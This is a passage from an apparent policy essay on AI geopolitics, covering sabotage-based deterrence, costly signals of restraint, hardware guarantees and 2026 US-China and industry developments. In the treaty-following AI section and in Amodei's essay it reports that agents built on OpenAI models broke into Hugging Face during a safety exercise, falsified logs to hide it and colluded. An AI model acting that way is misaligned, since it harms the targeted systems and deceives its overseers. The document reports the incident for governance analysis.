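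| Evidence | Satellites and radar can see missiles | Spies have to judge what a system could do |
| Attacker's identity | Usually clear | Often unclear |
| Result of the response | Near-certain devastation | Probably a delay |
| Timing | After the other side attacks | Before the other side has attacked anyone |

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is timing. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become a nuclear war because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, but say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

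The comparison with Iran gives MAIM little support. The United States could attack Iran's nuclear programme because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States leads in AI, MAIM requires a weaker state to attack a stronger one that has thousands of nuclear warheads. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China had no nuclear weapons until its first test in 1964.

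Other parts of the nuclear comparison are more accurate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical objects that few suppliers can make, so governments can try to control them. But AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, private companies develop most of it, and governments don't agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

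Hatz also reports an argument for MAIM. The Baruch Plan failed when only one side had the bomb, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in limiting the bomb's spread. If the same is true of AI, states might be more willing to negotiate when they can disable each other's projects.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

According to *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, people who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.

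Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

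They describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state's best choice is to do whatever the other does, and both do best when neither races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

How much a state must trust its rival depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Above 10, it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoff is low because the winner might lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse, but a confident government might disagree. If a credible threat of sabotage cut the payoff from 9 to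 2, each side would need much less trust in the other.

Katzke and Futerman would rather build trust through verification. They think it could work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That distinction already seems doubtful. Companies sell some of the same kinds of models that speed up their own research, and Abecassis notes that a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

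### How long would the projects stay vulnerable?

Sabotage works only while dangerous AI depends on a few large, visible sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It focuses on a treaty that would limit training and monitor data centres, but most of the changes that would make such a treaty harder to enforce would also weaken a threat of sabotage.

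Sabotage becomes harder over time, mainly because training needs less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, in two years it would need about 11,000 at the slow end and 28 at the fast end. Rivals could find a cluster of 11,000 chips, but probably not one of 28. Chips are also spreading to more countries, partly through smuggling, and researchers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites.

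Finished models are even harder to control. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a handful. Its files are easy to copy, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Rivals would therefore have to carry out any sabotage before the training run succeeded, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

Governments might also be unwilling to use force, though Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably enforce a treaty on others. He expects no clear warning before the point of no return, so he wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres. They could take these steps without halting AI development now or threatening anyone.

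### A truce or a legal order?

MAIM would meet one requirement of a rule-of-law order by restraining the strongest state. While it lasted, the other states would have the kind of check Pettit asks for, one that works whether or not the strongest state wants it to. States would have to enforce it themselves, but the same is true of most international law.

An order maintained by threats of sabotage would lack nearly every feature of the rule of law. States would have no agreed rule, so each would decide for itself what it could not tolerate and whether a rival had gone too far. The accused would get no hearing. Only states with skilled hackers or missiles could enforce anything, although Kenya and Brazil would be just as exposed to a dominant state as Russia or China.

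Sabotage might often be illegal. International law lets a state take countermeasures against another that has broken an obligation to it, but these must not involve force, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. Their argument resembles Bacon's case for preventive war against Spain, and Grotius's objection still applies.

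A treaty could change this. If the imagined treaty on training runs also said what other states could do to one that ignored the arbitration panel, sabotage would enforce a known rule. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to such agreements, and it might, if states reach them while their projects are still vulnerable to sabotage.

The ABM Treaty suggests how long such an agreement might last. It kept both superpowers vulnerable for three decades. In 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States no longer wanted the limit and withdrew. It gave the notice that the treaty required, so it broke no rule. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal.

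MAIM is therefore a truce that states might turn into law if they had enough time. It could prevent a decisive capability advantage, but if a project survived the sabotage and gave its owner one, MAIM could not restrain that owner. Any treaty would then last only if the owner had its own reasons to keep it.

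## Can the strongest state bind itself in a way others believe?

Strong rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power because they wanted something that people give only to those they trust. A state approaching a decisive capability advantage might accept limits for a similar reason. It would then have to convince the others that those limits would still hold once it had the advantage.

### Why would a strong party want limits?

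Seventeenth-century English kings were bad credit risks. The Stuarts forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and dismissed judges who displeased them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 largely solved this problem. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took much firmer control of taxes and spending. From 1701 the Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders had reason to expect repayment because many of them sat in Parliament or had friends there.

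North and Weingast's main evidence is the government's borrowing. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade. Having given up power over its subjects, the Crown could borrow the money to fight France.

Later research suggests that lenders were slower to trust the government. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution and rose and fell mostly with its wars. In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), David Stasavage found that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party friendlier to creditors, were in control. So the new rules may have mattered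 less than which party controlled Parliament.

Parliament could also enforce the bargain. It had fought and executed one king and driven out another within living memory, and North and Weingast think the threat of another removal helped make the Crown's promises believable. A state with a decisive capability advantage would face no foreign power that could hold it to its promises in this way.

John Ikenberry makes a similar argument about states in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or accept some limits in return for their cooperation. He thinks the United States chose limits after 1945, when it produced nearly half the world's output. It worked through the United Nations, the new monetary institutions and NATO, which gave weaker allies a say in its decisions. In return, it got an order that those allies would help maintain even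 after its lead shrank. Ikenberry points out that Western European governments asked the Americans to stay rather than forming an alliance against them, and that NATO outlived the Soviet Union.

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in a 2001 review that fear of the Soviet Union explains most of this cooperation, and that the institutions seldom stopped the United States from doing what it really wanted. The end of the gold-backed dollar in 1971 and the shutdown of the WTO's appeals system both support him. Ikenberry also assumes that the leader expects to decline and wants rules that will protect it later. A state that expected AI to keep it on top permanently would have less reason to make this bargain.

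The Crown wanted loans and the United States wanted allies, but a state that is pulling ahead in AI might mainly want to avoid being attacked before it has a decisive advantage.

### A promise not to destroy the others

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reduce the risk of such an attack. It defines restraint as a strategy by which a state shows that it would not threaten others' survival even if it became able to. It uses the term "trampling" for using a decisive advantage to destroy another country's independence.

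A promise of restraint requires far less of a state than a rule-of-law order does. The strongest state could keep that promise and still ignore trade rulings, exempt itself from limits on AI and bully its neighbours. But a state that can't get others to believe even this promise will probably struggle to get them to believe larger ones.

Patell and Guest don't assume that a decisive advantage is possible, since a rival might attack because it wrongly believed that one was coming. Because a rival's beliefs matter, they focus on the government even though private companies build most American AI. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google-owned DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, so a promise that covered only the Pentagon might not reassure them.

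Two problems make the promise hard to believe. Patell and Guest call one the "power shift" problem, which is Powell's model of shifting power applied to promises. A penalty that frightens a country today may seem trivial once its economy has grown tenfold, and a government's good behaviour under pressure from rivals is weak evidence of how it would behave without that pressure.

The other problem is "type shift". Political scientists call a state's hidden preferences its "type", and most of their models assume it stays fixed. But elections replace governments, and leaders change their minds. A rival may also suspect that a government will become more aggressive as domination comes within reach, since no official has ever held that much power.

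### Four ways to pay for a promise

Anyone can promise restraint, so a promise with no loss attached is weak evidence. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals, which sorts them by when a state takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what the state does later.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does payment depend on its conduct? | Example |
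|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Handing assets to a third party |

Quek and earlier writers mostly studied how a state shows that it is willing to fight. Sunk costs signal this fairly well, but Patell and Guest show that they don't work as a signal of restraint. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 100 from domination. A restrained state will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to convince its rival not to attack. An aggressive state will accept up to 110, because it also expects to gain 100 later. Any sunk cost too high for the aggressive state is therefore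 also too high for the restrained one. Instalment costs have the same flaw.

### The tying-hands game

Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out how large a penalty for breaking a promise would have to be. One state, the leader, is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained, and gains nothing from domination, or aggressive, and values domination at V. Only the leader knows which type it is. The leader first accepts a penalty, m, for breaking its promise. Its rival sees the size of the penalty and decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, each side loses c. If it waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

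Let V be 100 and c be 10. An aggressive leader that accepted a penalty of 60 would still gain 40 by breaking its promise. A penalty of 100 would remove that gain, so m must be at least 100 to deter it. With a penalty that large, neither kind of leader would attack, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces.

In this version, no penalty can reveal whether the leader is aggressive. An aggressive leader will accept a penalty of any size because it can keep its promise and get 0, which is better than being attacked and losing 10.

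Patell and Guest then add r, an aggressive leader's fear of leaving its advantage unused, since the rival might catch up. Such a leader will refuse the penalty only if it would rather fight now than accept it, which requires that breaking the promise and keeping it both be at least as bad as the war. Breaking it is that bad if 100 − m is −10 or less, so m must be at least 110. Keeping it is that bad if r is at least 10. The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs.

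| Penalty (m) | Fear (r) | Promise, then break it | Promise and keep it | Refuse, and fight now | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | −10 | Promises, waits and attacks |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | Promises and has no reason to break its word |
| 110 | 5 | −10 | −5 | −10 | Promises and keeps its word |
| 110 | 20 | −10 | −20 | −10 | Has no reason to promise, so it can reveal itself by refusing |

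Telling the two types of leader apart does not prevent war with an aggressive one; it only lets the rival know whom to attack. A penalty so large that the leader's type makes no difference is better for peace.

The type-shift problem has its own threshold for when a rival should attack. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by fighting now and 200 if a restrained leader later turned on it. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of the leader turning is at most 10/200, or 5 per cent. If each American election had a 3 per cent chance of bringing in an aggressive government, the chance over two elections would be almost 6 per cent, and the rival should attack.

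Patell and Guest think such a shift could make even the tying-hands signal fail, but that doesn't quite follow from their game. A penalty of 100 would deter an aggressive government whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later. A change of government is dangerous if the new leaders value domination too highly for the penalty to deter them, say at 300.

### Who would collect the penalty?

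The game assumes that the leader will pay a fine if it breaks its word. But if other states can't stop the leader from doing what it wants, they probably can't fine it either.

Patell and Guest first consider whether concern for its reputation would make the leading state keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Foreign governments could refuse to deal with the leading state, but a state that had outgrown the rest of the world might not care. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering as a country that others admired, but they doubt that this loss would be large enough to deter it.

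Congress, the courts and the army could still punish a president who ordered an attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest measures that would make it harder for one person to order one. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, and could require the president to consult it before using force.

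Existing American law leaves the president a lot of room to act without Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorisation has to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before any "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so it might not meet that definition. For covert operations, the law lets a president tell only eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, or delay telling anyone.

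Congress could close these gaps without any new technology, but doing so might not reassure foreign governments. Members of Congress answer to American voters, so they might approve an attack that benefited the country. New rules about AI weapons might also convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready.

### Could machines hold the leader to its word?

If no one could reliably punish the leader for attacking, the leader might set up a device or arrangement in advance that would punish it automatically or prevent the attack. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change a party's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options, as when a general burns his own boats. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for hard devices that make trampling difficult or impossible. They describe most of the ideas below as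 speculative and doubt that the United States would accept the more drastic ones today.

The leader could put something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it breaks its promise. Money is a poor choice because the leader may value it far less once AI has made it rich. If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, the leader can also wait until then to attack. AI chips avoid this second problem because the leader can use them without getting them back. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in another country, use them remotely for as long as it liked, and lose them if it attacked anyone.

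The other states would have to check how many chips the United States had elsewhere, because losing the ones abroad would matter little if it had ten times as many at home. The United States could gradually undo the arrangement by building new data centres at home. It might also seize the chips abroad by force, so the host country would have to be able to destroy them quickly. Attacking the host and the rival at once is harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it.

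Under **automatic degradation**, the leader's own assets shut down if sensors detect that it has attacked first. A switch might cut the power to its military data centres, for example. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If a party reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions, although Russia and China rejected the result. The precedent is limited because other states still had to apply the sanctions, and Iran was much weaker than those states.

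Both sides would need to trust the sensors. The leader would worry that an enemy could fake an American attack to disable American defences, while its rivals would worry that the leader could blind the sensors before a real attack. If the leader could cancel false alarms, it could also cancel real ones. It could also escape the shutdown by building new weapons without the switch, unless building them triggered the shutdown too. The sensors would then have to be able to recognise a secret weapons project.

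Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. The missile would only need to detect its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. Such weapons would not reassure rivals if the leader also kept a large arsenal without these limits.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules. For instance, each chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update every three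 months, and each update might need signatures from several governments.

Such chips could give weaker states a way to impose the penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one design in which each bloc of states could switch off much of the others' computing power by refusing to renew the chips' licences. Aarne and Petrie compare this to the threat of sabotage behind MAIM, but it would not require missiles. Even if the leader won a war, it could not restart its chips unless it could break the seals or force the others to sign new licences.

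Everyone would have to trust the chips' design, their manufacture and every step in between. If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Compromising a single device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Rival blocs could each build one of two processors that have to agree before the chip will run, so that neither bloc could exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor. States would also have to register chip factories and look for secret data centres.

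A state that could make its own chips could leave the arrangement by making them without the seal, but this would take time, and the others might notice and react. It would be worse if one state secretly found a flaw that let it lift the restrictions on all its chips at once while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, because the arrangement would then help the cheat get further ahead. The chips also can't detect how people will use the results of a calculation, so they can't distinguish a search for software flaws meant to fix them from one meant to exploit them. Petrie and colleagues think developing a secure enough design could take several years, which may be longer than the race allows.

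A dominant government might use AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, leaving nobody to refuse illegal orders unless the AI did. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want something else. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes how Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties. Under their proposal, an AI would normally follow instructions loyally but would refuse any action that broke a particular treaty. Before acting, it would spend some computing time reasoning about whether its plan was legal.

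*Mind The Gap* points out that the proposal assumes an AI can make this judgement and will act on it. Current systems are not that reliable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Even with a perfectly obedient system, somebody would need to decide what the treaty meant. An AI that had learned international law from the American lawyers who defended the invasion of Iraq might have judged the invasion lawful and found no reason to refuse to take part.

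Rivals would have to verify that every powerful American system refused to help with an attack, and that no other powerful systems existed. They would have to keep checking, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove most of its refusals. The owner could also switch off a treaty-following agent, then use another system or do the work by hand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of switching an agent off as an objection to commitment devices built into AI agents generally. Even an AI that followed the treaty might help invent a material or engine that other people later turned into a weapon.

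The problem of successors is most serious here because AI already helps build new AI. A system that won't help attack China might still help train one that will. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make such a rule last through many generations. If it did last, people might lose the ability to correct an AI whose goals turned out badly, and a government could use the same method to keep itself in power permanently.

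### Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

States might accept limits more readily while each could still end up as the weaker party, much as the people in Rawls's thought experiment choose rules without knowing their own place in society.

A model by Aarne and Petrie shows why a treaty is easier to agree before one state expects to win. Two states can either share the benefits of AI under a treaty, which is worth 1 to each, or race. Winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, so both prefer the treaty. If one state becomes 80 per cent sure of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it prefers to race. It would still sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. A state that was certain to win would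 sign only if it put that risk above a third.

The model treats defeat as no better than a catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it probably is. It also doesn't show how to keep states in the agreement. A state that signed at even odds would want to leave once its chance of winning rose to 80 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that good verification could prevent this by exposing a cheating state before it got far enough ahead.

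Under an early agreement, sharing would therefore have to begin before anyone had a decisive lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader could let its best models run on sealed chips that its rivals own. The rivals could use the models privately and the leader could not withdraw them, but nobody could copy them or remove their safeguards. Sharing models would still leave the United States able to run far more copies than China.

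The agreement could also be conditional on others joining. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of American states that have promised to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same. A sharing agreement might similarly take effect only when every serious contender had joined, so that no state risked giving up its lead while others kept racing.

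The leader and the followers would want different agreements. A leader would prefer to promise only that it won't threaten others' survival, so that it could keep the rest of its lead. The followers might prefer limits that stop it from getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie warn that followers who accept the weaker promise may have little left to bargain with by the time some unforeseen weapon appears.

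It may already be rather late for this kind of agreement. The United States knows it is ahead, and President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share its lead with China, according to VOA. But VOA also reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side can be certain which of them an agreement would benefit in ten years' time.

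### What the United States and China told each other in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026 and gave each other assurances about AI, but they did not agree on any written rules.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for dealing with dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents,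 then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese government's account referred to human control of AI in general and did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

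In terms of Patell and Guest's game, m is close to zero. Nobody can easily accuse a government of breaking a promise it never wrote down. If an American commander approved a list of 1,000 targets with one click, the two governments could argue indefinitely about whether a human had been involved. The promise also restricts who makes a decision but not what they decide, so a human president could order the conquest of another country without breaking it.

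In an earlier promise that was narrower but clearer, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that a White House statement included the pledge and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Biden left office two months later, so his successor would have to decide how much weight to give the pledge.

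Bessent's other remarks may have undone some of the reassurance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead over China. Four days earlier, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States still meant to win and had said little about what it would do afterwards.

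The talks could still be useful. Patell and Guest treat diplomacy as a supplement to costlier signals, partly because governments need somewhere to negotiate those signals. Regular meetings also let a rival check whether a new administration shares the last one's aims, which may help a little with type shift. The incident channel could prevent an accident from starting a war, but it can't show what the leader intends.

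### How uncertainty makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to convince others of its restraint if everyone were sure it would gain a decisive advantage, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. They think uncertainty is more realistic and makes reassurance much easier. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.

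Suppose again that a rival should attack only if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and then use it aggressively. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of aggression afterwards is 5 per cent or less. If the rival sees only a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, it can tolerate a chance of aggression of almost 17 per cent, since 0.3 × 0.17 is about 0.05. A new law on war powers and a few years of steady diplomacy might bring the rival's estimate of that chance down to 17 per cent, but probably not to 5 per cent.

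The strongest state's promise may not need to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years only needs to believe it will be safe until then. Escrow for a fixed period might cover those years, though it would fail if the advantage were permanent.

However, this makes it easier to prevent a war without making it easier to bind the winner. If the United States did gain a decisive advantage, its rivals would lose the uncertainty that had kept them patient, but by then they would also have lost their chance to act. Their doubts would have helped an aggressive leader as much as a restrained one, because the rivals would have waited in either case.

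## What happens when the party far ahead is a company?

A leading company, unlike a leading state, starts out under a government that can punish it. The American government can block a developer's exports, seize its data centres, jail its managers and enforce its contracts with smaller rivals, so law can hold between developers even when one is far ahead of the others.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by stealing a small rival's research, and the rival has no way to retaliate. If the government detects half of such thefts and fines the thief 30, the expected fine is 15, which is more than the developer would gain. This is true whether the developer is one month or five years ahead of its rival.

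A very large lead could still matter by making the government less able or less willing to punish the developer. If officials no longer understood the developer's systems, they might detect only a fifth of its thefts, and its expected loss would fall to 6. If the army, the banks and the power grid ran on those systems, a serious punishment might hurt the country more than the offence did. And a government that wanted a share of the developer's gains might not punish it at all.

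### The export-control order of June 2026

The Trump administration and Anthropic were already in conflict before the summer. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court blocked parts of these measures a month later, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

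On 2 June a White House executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models the company had released days before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide and also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

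The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The trigger seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to provide information about security weaknesses in websites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites a security executive who thought this kind of information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

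On 26 June Commerce exempted some "trusted partners", and Anthropic said that American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it look for and address security problems. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

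The order's legal basis was weak. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated similar cloud services as outside these rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

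A single letter made Anthropic withdraw what were probably the strongest models anyone had released, so the company clearly had no decisive capability advantage. The order was a limited test, though, because it restricted foreigners' access. Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using the models and training their successors. The first users to get Mythos back were those protecting the country's infrastructure, which was an early hint that the country depended on Anthropic's models.

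The order was a poor example of the rule of law. Fuller wanted rules to be general, public and prospective, but Commerce sent an unpublished letter to a single company about models it had already released. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary kind of licensing and says it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The court's decision in March comes closer to Waldron's idea of a constrained state, because a judge made the government stop doing part of what it wanted.

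The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release. She distinguishes a proper process, with published thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Officials could publish the thresholds and still keep their tests classified, as they have done for decades with encryption and computer hardware. She thinks developers have gone along because they expect resisting to hurt them more than complying. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models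 the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

### The companies propose limits on themselves

In September Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together like fanatics, which would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

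1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notes that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. That lead averages about seven months by Epoch AI's figures, so the slowdown could not last as long as he hoped unless the lead grew or China agreed to slow down too.

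The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, however, that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning.

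At the White House on 29 September, six technology executives signed an accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that it has no legal force. The accord doesn't provide for a government auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

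On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety, without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful.

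They want to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, a model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier. He admits that developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

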